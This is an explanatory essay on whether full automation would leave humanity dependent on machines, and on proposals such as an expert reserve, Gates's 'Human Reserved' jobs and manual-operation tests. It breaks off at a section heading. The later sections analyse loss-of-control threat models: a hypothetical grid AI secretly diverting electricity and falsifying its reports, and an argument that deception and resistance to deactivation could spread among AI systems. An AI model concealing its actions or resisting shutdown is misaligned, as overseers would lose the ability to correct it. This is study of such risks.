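# Whether full automation would leave humanity dependent on machines, and the case for keeping a reserve of human experts

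## What full automation and dependence mean

Full automation is a state in which machines do all economically useful work, physical and mental, at lower cost than people. No economy has reached it. Economists and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) discuss it as a possible end point of present trends. Most of that discussion concerns wages, jobs and who would own the machines, and a smaller part concerns skill. People who no longer practise medicine, engineering or farming for a living may in time lose the ability to do that work and to run, repair or replace the machines that took it over. Some writers argue that this would leave humanity exposed if the machines failed or turned hostile. One proposed remedy is an expert reserve, a group of people paid to maintain skills no longer in demand so that they can act if machines fail. Other writers think full automation would be worth having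 without a reserve, and some think a reserve would be far too little.

### Full and partial automation

Cost matters in the definition as much as the word "all". Under full automation, people might still be able to set a bone or design a bridge, but nobody would have a commercial reason to hire them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces many of the disagreements among economists about future employment to whether they expect general-purpose AI to eventually do nearly all economically valuable tasks more cost-effectively than people. Under full automation, machines would do all such tasks more cost-effectively, including manual work.

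Under partial automation, machines do much of the work and people supervise. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial control, quotes an earlier remark that even highly automated systems, such as power networks, need people for supervision, adjustment, maintenance, expansion and improvement. Under full automation, machines do those jobs too.

In a partly automated hospital, software reads the scans and a radiologist signs the report, a robot operates while a surgeon stands by, and a pharmacist reviews the orders that a stock program places. In a fully automated hospital, machines handle diagnosis, surgery, drug manufacturing and drug supply, and other machines maintain this equipment, so the only people in the building are patients and their visitors.

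Human supervision can weaken well before it disappears. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount evidence against it. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when the correction took extra effort. If a radiologist signs every AI-generated report without reading it, she is not supervising the system, and her hospital is closer to full automation than it would appear from its staff list.

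### Reliance and dependence

Reliance on others is ordinary and mostly harmless. A city grows almost none of its own food, so it relies on farmers. If some of them quit, others can sell to the city, newcomers can learn the work from people still doing it, and stored food covers part of the gap. Reliance on machines becomes dependence when people could not end it without grave harm because no working alternative remains. The difference lies in whether an alternative exists, how long switching to it would take, and what harm would occur in the meantime.

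The partly automated hospital does fairly well on these tests. If the surgical robot breaks down, the surgeon standing by takes over, and operations run late. She has a fallback skill, the ability to do a task unaided when the machine that normally does it is unavailable or wrong. In the fully automated hospital, nobody can operate when the robot fails, and nobody in the neighbouring hospitals can either. Training new surgeons takes most of a decade, even with experienced surgeons to teach them, while a patient with a burst appendix can die within days.

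No single test settles whether people depend on machines. Suppose nobody alive can make a certain drug. If the stock lasts five years and chemists could relearn the process in one, the lost knowledge is a nuisance, but if the stock lasts only a month, people will die. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), a mathematical treatment of how much checking skill an organisation has to keep, makes the point that training begun in response to a problem cannot protect decisions made before the training takes effect. The paper adds that good average performance need not mean adequate performance during an interruption, so a hospital whose machines outperform human doctors on every normal day may still be badly prepared for the day the machines stop. The paper's model covers only a specified error and the recognised loss of a specified checking channel, but the point about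 timing does not depend on those details.

### How skill disappears

Deskilling is the loss of a skill a person or profession once had, through lack of practice. Many past cases did society little damage. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, mentions how gunpowder put archers and swordsmen out of work and the printing press did the same to scribes. In those cases other people knew how to cast guns and set type, so a new human skill replaced the old one and did the same job. Full automation would not replace the lost skill with another human one.

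In the hospital, surgeons who trained before the robots arrived would grow slower and less confident, a kind of loss that clinical researchers have begun to measure, but they would still remember a good deal. A failure to train new surgeons would be harder to reverse. Young doctors who never operated would never acquire the skill, so the profession would lose it when the last practising generation retired, even if no individual surgeon forgot anything. The hospital could call surgeons back from retirement for some years, until none were left.

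Books and recordings would preserve only part of a surgeon's skill, because much of it is tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing a job and which manuals and records do not fully capture. A textbook can name the layers of tissue, but surgeons learn how hard to pull on them by operating on patients. Bainbridge thought the same was true of industrial plants. She wrote that knowledge of how a process behaves develops only through use and feedback, and that people taught it in a classroom without practical exercises will probably not understand or remember much of it.

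Supersession, a separate problem from deskilling, is the growth of machine ability beyond anything human experts ever had, so that past human skill is no longer enough to run the system. The hospital's machines might perform operations that no surgeon ever performed, with drugs that no pharmacologist understands. A surgeon with every skill her profession had in 2026 could then be unable to work out what the machines had done to the patients on a ward. *Position*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML that calls for research on a reserve of human technical skill, treats deskilling and supersession as two trends that compound each other. Regular practice can slow deskilling, but it does nothing about supersession if people practise the old way of doing the job.

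### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote the best-known account of how automation weakens the human skills it still depends on. Her account mainly covers operators of industrial processes, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

She first argues that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates whatever he can and leaves the operator the tasks he could not work out how to automate. The machine then handles routine control, while the operator monitors it and, when something goes wrong, calls someone more experienced or takes over.

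Operators need skill to take over from an automated system, but monitoring it doesn't maintain that skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills decay without use, especially skill in judging when and how much to adjust, so an expert who has spent years watching may now handle the plant like a beginner. He will also find it hard to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or a mistake in his last correction. His knowledge of the plant also becomes harder to recall as he uses it less often. Bainbridge noted that operators on manual plants may come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process is doing. An operator who has to act at once in an emergency has no time to do this.

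Human operators usually have to take over from an automated system when something is wrong with the process and unusual actions are necessary. This requires more skill than average, but lack of practice has made the operators less skilled.

Watching the machine is no easier, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Automatic alarms can replace the human monitor, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. More fundamentally, if the computer was installed because it decides faster and takes more into account than a person can, checking its decisions in real time is, as Bainbridge put it, "an impossible task" for a person.

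She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Her "final irony" was that the most successful systems, which rarely need human help, may need the greatest investment in training. She suggested giving operators a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator, but warned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. A regulator could make such practice compulsory by setting a practice floor, the minimum amount of hands-on work or testing a person must complete to stay qualified.

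Bainbridge reasoned from other researchers' studies and from cases she knew. Her paper describes a mechanism but doesn't estimate how fast operators lose their skill or how often takeovers go wrong, both of which would have to be measured.

### When no operators remain

Bainbridge wrote that there would "always be a substantial human involvement", because some automation would not repay its cost and because the public would not accept high-risk systems with no human component. Full automation rules out the first reason by definition. Public reluctance might last longer, but people would have to keep refusing machines that did the work better and more cheaply.

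Her rusty operator had at least run the plant once, and he had a supervisor to call. A fully automated hospital has no one with that experience and no supervisor, so when a surgical robot fails, another machine has to take the case, and the patient depends on that backup working. Engineers worry about common-cause failure in such systems, in which one fault or event disables many systems and their backups at once. For example, a bad software update could disable both the robot and its spare.

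Bainbridge advised letting processes shut down automatically when shutdown is simple and cheap. An aircraft in flight cannot safely do this, and neither can a hospital in the middle of surgery. When a failure unfolds within seconds, too fast for any person to respond, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary whatever the investment. She concluded that if designers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the process at all. A society can make that choice before it automates everything. Once it has automated everything and lost the human skills, it can no longer decline to build, and stopping would itself do grave harm.

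### How far automation had gone by late 2026

The economy of late 2026 was still far from full automation. Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in any of their functions. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the answers by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that 24.6% said yes in the survey covering late September and early October 2026, up from 17.3% in November 2025. Among health care and social assistance businesses, 27.6% said yes. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged the six latest surveys and found 40.7% for firms with 250 or more employees, compared with 21% to 24% for those with fewer than 50.

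Most of this use supplemented human work rather than replacing it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper covering November 2025 to January 2026, found that 66% of firms using AI used it solely to augment tasks, and that only 2% of firms had AI-related job cuts. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years, and on average they expected it to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three. Both studies predate the strongest models of late 2026, so they may understate AI's effects by the end of that year.

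Total employment figures can also hide a change in who gets hired. Bengio and colleagues cite research from the United States and Denmark that found no link between AI and overall employment. They also cite several studies in which employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell among early-career workers but held steady or grew among older ones. If that pattern lasts, those occupations will be training fewer successors while their current experts are still working, with little change in the total number of jobs.

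Tests of what AI systems can do show faster progress. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work. In 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that the best agent, Anthropic's Fable 5, did work at least as good as the professional's on 15.8% of projects. The best score at the benchmark's release, less than a year earlier, was 2.5%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9% of the 122 long professional tasks in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*.

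High scores on such tests would not show that full automation had arrived. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks and concluded that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to imply the end-to-end automation of a digital profession. The tests also leave out physical work, including most of what happens on a hospital ward. Machines also could not yet be trusted to grade one another. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge instead of its human evaluators, the judge passed 17.9% of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the humans had passed 6.3%.

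### Machines that fail and machines that turn on people

The worry about dependence covers two dangers that writers sometimes conflate. Machines may stop working or make mistakes, as when the power goes out or a diagnostic program misreads a disease it was not trained on. Machines may also act against people, either because someone directs them to or because they are misaligned, meaning that they tend to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of their developers, their users or society. Bengio and colleagues treat reliability and loss of control as separate risks.

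If the hospital's surgical robots simply stop, a competent surgeon could walk in and start work, because the operating theatre, instruments and drug store are all still there. If the machines are acting against people, the same surgeon may find the doors locked and the shelves empty, since machines run the drug supply too. A breakdown is also easier to notice. Machines that conceal what they are doing could treat patients for months before anyone had reason to suspect them, and noticing would take medical skill.

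Bainbridge wrote only about failure and error, whereas *Position* is about power. It uses "strategic resilience" to mean that people, rather than advanced AI, keep control of critical systems.

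## The argument that dependence on machines would be dangerous

People worried about depending on machines long before machines could do most of their work. The modern argument is that competition pushes people to hand tasks to machines, people then lose the ability to do those tasks, and they eventually depend on the machines too much to switch them off, however badly the machines behave. Writers developed this argument over more than a century, and the early versions lack parts that the later ones rely on.

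### From a 1909 story to the off switch

In *The Machine Stops*, the English novelist E. M. Forster (1909) imagined people living alone in underground rooms, where a single worldwide Machine supplies air, food, music and medicine at the press of a button. The authorities abolish respirators, which people need to visit the surface, and hardly anyone objects. The people who understood the whole Machine left full directions when they died, but each of their successors has mastered only a portion.

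The breakdown begins with faults in the music, followed by mouldy fruit and stinking bathwater. People complain about each fault and then get used to it. When their beds stop appearing, the committee in charge of repairs admits that the Mending Apparatus, which fixes everything else, itself needs repair. The inhabitants of Sumatra are asked only then to learn how the central power station in France works. Communications fail all over the world, then light and air, and the people underground die. One character has met exiles living on the surface and expects them to carry on.

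The people in Forster's "The Machine Stops" gave up their skills for comfort. They had no rivals to keep up with, so a more cautious city would not have been driven out by competition.

The best-known later version is in a manifesto by the terrorist Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years. The Washington Post printed it in 1995. In one passage he imagines something close to full automation, where machines can do everything better than people and no human effort is necessary. He thought people would gradually become dependent on the machines, without deliberately handing over power or having it seized from them. They would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, until the decisions that kept the system running were too complex for people to make. By then, he wrote, people would be unable to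 turn the machines off, because doing so "would amount to suicide".

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, came across the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and learned that Kaczynski had written it only when he turned the page. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured a friend of Joy's. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and "criminally insane", but saw "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage". Someone can accept that reasoning without accepting Kaczynski's programme, which was to destroy industrial society. Once people depend on machines, the reasoning counts against the programme, since Kaczynski compared shutting the machines down to suicide.

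Joy also took his worries to the computer designer Danny Hillis, who told him the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Hillis was talking about people merging with robots, and his answer is less comforting when applied to dependence, because the people in Kaczynski's scenario become dependent by getting used to each small change.

The people in Kaczynski's passage are helpless because the system has become too complex for them to run. The passage does not mention lost skill, and they could be as capable as their grandparents. Forster described nearly the opposite, a society that still has the directions for its Machine but no longer has anyone who can put them together.

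Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, added competition to the argument and brought its other parts together. They expect a company that refuses to use AI to lose out to its competitors, as a clothing maker that kept manual looms would have. In their illustrative story, companies first let AI systems draft emails and later put them in charge of whole departments. The systems come to deal mainly with one another, and business moves too fast for people to follow, which gives companies a reason to hand over still more. People have little incentive to learn difficult things they no longer need to know. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the outcome "enfeeblement", in which people have lost both their know-how and their understanding of how civilisation works, and rely on machines completely.

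*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Hendrycks wrote with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, extends the argument to armed forces. Even if its civilians could manage well without AI, a government might be unable to take AI out of its military because it would then face rivals that had kept it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), an analysis published in October, distinguishes whether people can stop a machine from whether they can do without it, two questions that earlier writers tended to treat as one. The Sienickis argue that an off switch solves the problem if people notice the danger in time, can reach the components responsible, and can stop them without creating a greater hazard. An organisation may have the legal authority and physical access to shut a system down but still face strong pressure to leave it running, because it has no other way to keep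 essential services going. The Sienickis do not regard this as inevitable, since independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested procedures for switching over would all make stopping less disruptive. They think the main question is whether people could in practice take back what they have delegated to machines, whatever their formal rights.

### The premises

The combined argument has three premises and a conclusion:

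1. Competition rewards delegation. Companies and states that hand work to machines outperform those that keep people doing it.
2. Unused skill fades. People who stop doing the work lose the ability to do it, and their successors never gain it.
3. Systems grow too complex for people to run. Even people with all the old skills could not take over.
4. Therefore the cost of stopping the machines rises until stopping is no longer a real option.

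The premise about competition is partly empirical, and Hendrycks and colleagues support it with industrial disasters. Ford, under pressure from foreign rivals, planned to develop its Pinto in only 25 months and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. Boeing rushed out an updated airliner to compete with Airbus, and two crashes killed 346 people. These cases show that competition can make companies careless about safety, which is different from making them give up human skill. The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands, is a closer parallel because the company had cut back on maintenance and staff training there as profits fell.

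*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that organisations save money immediately when they replace workers, but deplete the human ability needed to maintain what they have built. The savings appear in the accounts, while the lost ability may go unnoticed until something breaks.

It is an assumption that this pressure would continue all the way to full automation. The Sienickis point out that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination between rivals and the commercial value of reliability can change which choices are profitable. For example, if insurers charged hospitals heavily for having no competent surgeon on the premises, keeping one might be cheaper.

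The premise about skill is the best supported by evidence, at least for individuals, through Bainbridge's work on operators and later clinical research. *AI Debris* (2026), a paper on what failed AI systems leave behind, adds that organisations often expect to regain their old abilities once they remove a system, but may then be short of skilled staff and tacit knowledge and have less confidence in human judgement.

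It is much less certain whether a whole society could pass a point of no return. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model with three axioms: learning requires some existing ability, learning requires practice, and disuse causes forgetting. Together these can trap people at a low level of skill, because they relearn slowly and, if they delegate more as the machine pulls further ahead of them, also practise less. The model has two stable states, one in which people remain capable and one in which their ability has collapsed. The shift to collapse is sudden and comes when AI capability passes about 0.85 on the model's scale. Once human ability is close to zero, recovery takes far longer than institutions plan for.

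More encouragingly, the same model predicts that occasional machine failures strengthen human ability, and that a rule requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI preserves most of it. All of these results follow from the model's axioms and how it combines them. People are known to forget skills they don't use, but the threshold of 0.85 is a prediction, not a measurement of any real profession.

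The premise about complexity is the most speculative. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on AI in critical infrastructure, concludes that the opacity, speed and autonomy of AI systems make it harder for people to intervene, so the person formally in charge during an incident may not be in control of it. But this finding is about whether people can intervene in time, and does not show that they could never learn to run the infrastructure.

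The premise also has to mean that no team, given time to study, could run the system. It is not enough that no single person understands all of it, because probably no engineer today understands every part of a national power grid, yet teams of engineers run grids. Kaczynski wrote only that such a stage "may be reached". Engineers could also prevent it by keeping manual controls or choosing simpler designs, if somebody were willing to pay for them.

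### How much the conclusion proves

If all three premises hold, stopping the machines does become harder. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), each decision to rely on AI makes acting without it slightly harder, until reversal is practically impossible even if everyone can see the risk. Hendrycks and colleagues add that when AI systems run something like a power grid, many people may not want them to be easy to switch off, because an easy off switch would threaten the supply.

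Going from "expensive" to "no longer a real option" also assumes that the machines supply goods people cannot go without, and that nobody has kept another way of supplying them. Full automation makes the first assumption very likely to hold, but the second depends on whether a society chooses to keep an alternative.

The conclusion also does not show that dependence is dangerous. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares future AI infrastructure with power grids, which people already cannot shut off without immense harm. This comparison supports the argument but also weakens it, since few people think they should give up electricity. Farming is an even clearer example, because most of humanity would die if it stopped, yet hardly anyone regards it as a trap. The harm from stopping the machines matters only if there is a real chance that they will stop by themselves or that people will need to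 stop them. The size of that chance depends on other facts, such as whether one fault could disable many systems at once.

Whether a country could give up its machines also depends on how quickly it had to do so. A country that could not survive without them next month might be able to in twenty years, if it kept them running while it trained people and built alternatives. Kaczynski's comparison with suicide fits an abrupt shutdown much better than a slow withdrawal, which is possible only while the machines keep working and do nothing to prevent it.

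### If the machines fail

If machines fail, people lose what the machines supplied, beginning with power, food and medicine, and stocks could run out before anyone is trained to take over. Suppose a country of ten million people automated its power grid and drug supply thirty years ago. Fifty thousand people there need insulin every day to stay alive, and the warehouses hold enough for eight weeks. Hospital generators have fuel for ten days. Training crews to run the grid by hand takes two years, and training people to make insulin takes three.

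A fault could stop the machines that control the grid, along with the machines that would repair them. The country's drug factories would then stop too, even if they did not share the fault, because they would have no electricity. The Sienickis treat this spread of failure from one service to another as a separate danger from common-cause failure.

| Time since the stoppage | Supplies | Human skill |
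|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The power goes off and hospital generators start | The government appeals for anyone who has ever run a grid |
| Day 10 | The generators run out of fuel and the refrigerators warm up | A few dozen retired engineers have come forward, but the network has changed since their time |
| Week 8 | The last insulin runs out, if it has not already spoiled | New trainees have had less than two months of lessons |
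| Year 2 | Power returns to some districts | The first crews run parts of the grid by hand |
| Year 3 | A factory produces insulin again | The first trained chemists and plant operators start work |

Training takes three years, or 156 weeks, and the stock lasts eight, so the country has 148 weeks without insulin. Doubling the stock would shorten the gap only to 140 weeks, and halving the training time would still leave 70. To avoid a gap entirely, the country would have needed almost twenty times the stock it had, kept cold throughout. Food and clean water would also run short, probably sooner, and those shortages would kill many more people, but the insulin shortage is easier to calculate.

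The two-year wait for power may be optimistic. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that transformers can take years to replace, so if the fault had also burned out large transformers, trained crews would have had to wait for replacements.

A real country could measure some of these numbers for itself, including how much insulin it has, how long its generators run and how long it takes to train an operator. The argument depends most on the assumption that the machines stay broken. If they are working again within eight weeks, and the stock has stayed cold, nobody dies for lack of insulin. If a neighbouring country still has a working factory and a separate grid, imports could fill the gap. The danger is as bad as it looks only if the failure is total, lasts for years and affects everyone who might help.

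Even then, the country would eventually recover from the catastrophe. The Sienickis insist on distinguishing this from a catastrophe that permanently prevents recovery. Showing that a failure could spread is much easier than showing that humanity could never recover from it, and a long period without recovery does not prove that recovery is impossible. In Forster's story, too, only the people who live inside the Machine die.

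### If the machines are hostile

Suppose instead that the same country's machines never fail, but the energy minister discovers that the system running the grid has been diverting 5% of the electricity to unauthorised data centres and hiding this in its reports. She has the legal power to shut the system down and a switch that works, but using it would start the same eight-week clock. She can either accept the loss of 5% of the country's electricity or stop the theft and cause tens of thousands of deaths. She will almost certainly leave the system running, and she will probably do the same if the figure rises to 10% the following year.

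Dependence gives hostile machines leverage because people will tolerate nearly anything that harms them less than disconnecting the machines would. The machines do not have to issue a threat, since a minister can work out the consequences of disconnection for herself. Unlike in a breakdown, people can choose whether to lose the supply, but dependence has made losing it too damaging for them to resist.

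Unlike a country whose machines have broken down, the minister's country is still receiving insulin, so she could spend three years training people before using the switch. That plan works only if the system does not interfere. A system that acts against people would have an incentive to disrupt the training, and could do so if it also ran the schools and the communications network.

People in 2026 have leverage over AI systems, because the systems need them to build chips, maintain power stations and repair data centres. Full automation would remove that leverage. Kuno, the rebel in Forster's story, tells his mother that people survive only because the Machine still needs them, and that "if it could work without us, it would let us die". A fully automated economy could, by definition, work without people. Whether it would let anyone die depends on how the machines behave, which the dependence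 argument does not cover.

Hostility must therefore be a separate premise. The earlier *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes "passive" loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, from "active" loss of control, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control. Competition, fading skill and growing complexity could cause passive loss of control by themselves, and people might then lose influence gradually, without any crisis. Active loss of control also requires that some systems be able to work against people and tend to do so.

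Hendrycks and colleagues give a reason to expect this, based on evolution. Companies copy the AI systems that perform best and drop the others. If deceiving people or resisting deactivation helps a system perform well or stay in use, those traits will spread even though nobody wanted them. In their story, by the time such systems begin to do harm, it is "all but impossible to deactivate them". The reasoning is plausible, but it assumes that developers would fail to notice these traits or would keep choosing them anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues propose regulation and international agreements to prevent that, so they evidently do not think the outcome is certain.

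People could have the same leverage without a hostile machine. Kaczynski also considers a future in which people keep control of the machines, but only a tiny elite controls the large systems and everyone else has become economically superfluous. Whoever runs the grid could use the eight-week clock in the same way as the machine that stole the electricity, and the minister would be just as reluctant to disconnect the system.

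In either situation, people who could run the grid by hand would weaken the leverage even if they never did so. The minister holds back because using the switch would harm the country, and a trained crew with a working insulin factory would reduce that harm to a level the country could bear.

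## The proposal to keep a reserve of human experts

Under full automation, no business would employ people who could run a power grid by hand or make insulin without machines, so a country that wanted such people would have to pay them itself. *Position*, the ICML paper, proposes a state-funded body of such experts, called a Strategic Human Capacity Reserve. The reserve is meant to keep people in power over critical systems, so it is closer to a defence policy than to a jobs programme.

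Deskilling and supersession, the two trends behind the proposal, need different remedies. Practice slows deskilling. To deal with supersession, a country needs either people who keep up with what the machines are doing or simpler equipment that people can run without understanding the machines.

### What researchers would need to find out

*Position* lists three subjects that need further study: threat modelling, skill measurement and policy.

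Threat modelling means working out what could go wrong and what people would then have to do. For a three-day software outage, a country needs surgeons and grid operators who can start within the hour. For a fault that lasts years, it also needs people who can make drugs, repair transformers and teach. If the machines might be hostile, reservists also need ways to communicate, travel and enter buildings without relying on the machines.

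Skill is harder to measure than a stockpile of oil, because counting diplomas doesn't show how many surgeons can still operate unaided. *The generative paradox* (2026), a paper on AI and human capability, treats a society's expertise as a stock that grows when people practise work with real consequences and shrinks when skills go unused or experts leave. It suggests indicators such as how many people can work independently, how they are distributed, how well organisations recover when automation fails, and apprenticeship rates. The paper calls this a hypothesis, and nobody has yet validated it as a measure.

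Outsiders also struggle to tell whether experts have kept their skills. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026), a mathematical paper on insurance against AI failures, finds that selling more liability cover does not reveal which firms have kept competent people unless insurers inspect how those people work. A hospital with practised surgeons can hold the same insurance contract as one whose surgeons only sign forms. A government would face the same difficulty with its own reserve, whose managers would have every reason to report that its experts were still competent.

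Policy for the reserve covers who pays the reservists, who commands them and when they may take over from the machines, all of which depend on what the reserve is for.

### The case for paying people to stay in practice

Experts take much longer to train than most emergencies allow. Suppose the imaginary country of ten million people had kept a crew of practising chemists and plant operators, with their own small factory, who could deliver insulin six weeks after the grid and drug factories failed. The eight-week stock of insulin would last until the new supply arrived.

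But the crew would need electricity, and hospital generators run for only ten days, so the country would also need people who could restore power to the factory and the cold stores within that time. A reserve may save nobody if it covers only some of the jobs that depend on one another in this way.

A reserve can also help against faults that nobody predicted. Engineers who try to make surgical robots safer have to anticipate how the robots might fail. A human surgeon is equally useful whether a software update, a cyberattack or a solar storm has stopped the robots, provided the surgeon is available and does not depend on whatever has broken.

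A reserve would also make switching machines off less harmful. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) discusses emergencies in which a government has to restrict or shut down critical infrastructure to contain an AI system. It recommends preparing society for the harm the shutdown itself would cause. It considers this much more tractable than slowing AI development, which is politically contentious, or solving alignment, which remains technically uncertain. An expert reserve would be one way to prepare. The energy minister whose grid system is stealing electricity could then credibly threaten to disconnect it.

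Another reason to start early is that a government can disband a reserve at any time but cannot easily create one after the last practitioners have died. Brookings' *Repaying the inheritance* (2026) argues that people whose expertise predates AI are responsible for the current productivity gains, and that the conditions which produced their expertise are disappearing. It argues that protecting those conditions now would cost little, while repairing them in twenty years would cost a great deal, partly because fewer people would know how. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* calls the accumulated shortfall "capability debt".

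The Brookings essay argues for preserving expertise mainly so that people can direct AI tools and catch their mistakes. Under full automation, machines would do that too, so this reason would no longer apply. The case for a reserve would then rest entirely on the chance that the machines fail or that people need to stop them.

### A job guarantee as insurance

*Working Memory*, a Substack essay, proposes a much larger scheme for the United States, a National Job Guarantee that would pay millions of displaced workers to practise and preserve the skills on which civilisation was built. The essay responds to a scenario by the firm Citrini Research in which AI causes mass white-collar unemployment by 2028. It defends the expense as "an insurance policy" against collapse, arguing that people pay trillions of dollars in premiums against hazards that never occur and nobody calls that money wasted.

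The author's inspiration is a museum village north of Pittsburgh that teaches blacksmithing, butter churning and wool spinning. The job guarantee would preserve these crafts along with structural welding, punch-card computing and programming languages that AI now handles more cheaply. The author prefers this to a basic income, arguing that people receiving one would feel humiliated and uncertain because they would still depend on systems they neither understand nor control.

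Old crafts need few inputs, which would matter if a disaster destroyed most of industry. They would be much less useful if the factories were intact and only the machines running them had failed. A wool spinner cannot restart an insulin plant, and people would run out of insulin long before they ran out of clothes. A scheme that has to employ millions will be limited to skills that millions can learn, which rules out most surgery and grid engineering. But a large programme might be easier to keep going, because its workers would produce things other people could use and millions of employees would vote against closing it.

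### Tests of running without AI

A regulator could instead require each hospital, power station or factory to prove that its own staff can run it without AI before AI takes over. If a chemical plant's managers wanted an AI system to set temperatures and flow rates, for example, the regulator might test the plant's operators on an unannounced date. With the AI system off, they would have to bring the plant under stable manual control within 30 minutes and then run it for 72 hours. If they failed, the AI system could give advice but not control anything.

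Shutting the plant down safely would not be enough to pass the test, because it would stop making insulin. Many plants have separate safety equipment that stops the process when pressure or temperature gets too high, which protects people nearby.

*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a framework for firms that rely on AI, explains why such tests are necessary. Firms routinely name human oversight as their protection against AI failure. The paper accepts this only if the manual process has enough staff, and they can still work without the AI and practise often enough to stay capable. If a firm has dismantled the old process or let it decay, the paper calls the fallback "fictional", even if the firm's risk register lists it. Where no human fallback is possible, the paper recommends planning how to leave the service and designing systems so that one AI provider can replace another. Switching providers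 helps when the failure is limited to one of them.

A test before the handover measures operators' skills when they are sharpest, because they have been running the plant by hand until then. The regulator would have to repeat the test for as long as the AI system ran the plant. A fully automated plant would have no operators, so the rule would force its owner to employ some just to pass. This would create a reserve of experts spread across thousands of sites, with each owner paying for part of it.

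### Gates's "Human Reserved" jobs

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates made a proposal in August 2026 that sounds similar. Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026) reported that he wants society to leave certain jobs and tasks to people even when AI or robots could do them. He calls these jobs "Human Reserved", after nature reserves, which society could develop but chooses to protect.

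Gates gives different reasons. In *Guest essay*, an abridged version of his text, he says that letting machines take over a role may displace many people who cannot easily change jobs. He doubts that a 55-year-old who has spent his career in construction would find work in an elder care facility fulfilling. He also thinks some tasks should be left to people because of what they mean to those on the receiving end. He writes that there is no technical reason a robot couldn't tell a patient she has an incurable disease, but that it shouldn't. ThePrint quotes him on the carers who looked after his father, who had Alzheimer's disease: "No robot could or should have done it."

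The case for an expert reserve depends on the possibility that machines will fail, while both of Gates's reasons would hold even if they never did. The reserve would also justify keeping different jobs. HR Reporter's *‘Human reserved’* lists childcare and jury duty among Gates's examples, but neither would help restart a power grid. An expert reserve would need grid operators and drug chemists, even though their customers may not care whether a person or a machine does the work.

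In a Human Reserved job, a person does the work instead of a machine, whereas with an expert reserve, machines could do nearly all the work while a small number of people stayed in practice. Gates told Axios that in the most extreme version, perhaps 40% of jobs might initially qualify as Human Reserved, a far larger share than an expert reserve would need.

Some of his protections would also be temporary, with AI phased in over years or decades. This would help a 55-year-old builder, who could keep working until he retires. But if nobody younger has joined the trade by then, the country would lose the skill when he leaves.

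Gates's scheme could preserve useful skills by accident. He wants education and mental health care to keep a human in charge, and HR Reporter describes a similar arrangement for health care generally. Doctors who make real decisions would keep more of their judgement than doctors who never see a patient. No government had adopted a Human Reserved framework when HR Reporter wrote about it, and Gates had not settled who would choose the reserved jobs or how to stop employers using automation to get around the rules.

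### Choosing the skills and the people

A country could choose skills for its reserve by considering whether people can manage without a service for as long as newcomers take to learn to provide it. Making insulin is a high priority because the stock would run out long before newcomers finished training. Tailoring is less urgent, since clothes last for years and people could relearn much of the trade in that time. The choice also depends on how many lives are at stake and on the chain of other skills each service requires.

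A country could train reservists to understand its newest machines, but this may become impossible as the machines improve. It could instead keep an older insulin factory with manual valves and instruments that people can read. The old factory would produce less at a higher cost, but its crew would not need to know how newer factories work.

Some experts would have to monitor the machines anyway, to notice when something was wrong. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026), an essay on the future of pure mathematics, proposes public offices whose mathematicians would examine the logic of machine-generated reasoning used in infrastructure, cryptography, medicine and finance. They would check the mathematics that doctors and engineers rely on, but would not replace them. Checking a machine's work and doing its job by hand are different skills, and a country might need both. If a mathematician found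 an error in a power grid's control program, somebody would still have to run the grid while others corrected the program.

The number of reservists depends on how much service the country wants in an emergency. It needs enough surgeons near patients to handle burst appendixes and difficult births, but not every hip replacement. Some must also be able to teach, since a long failure would require many more surgeons than the country could afford to keep in reserve. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* includes a formula for the size of a reserve of human checkers, based on a chosen target and assumptions about how fast their ability fades and how fast training restores it.

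### Real work or drills

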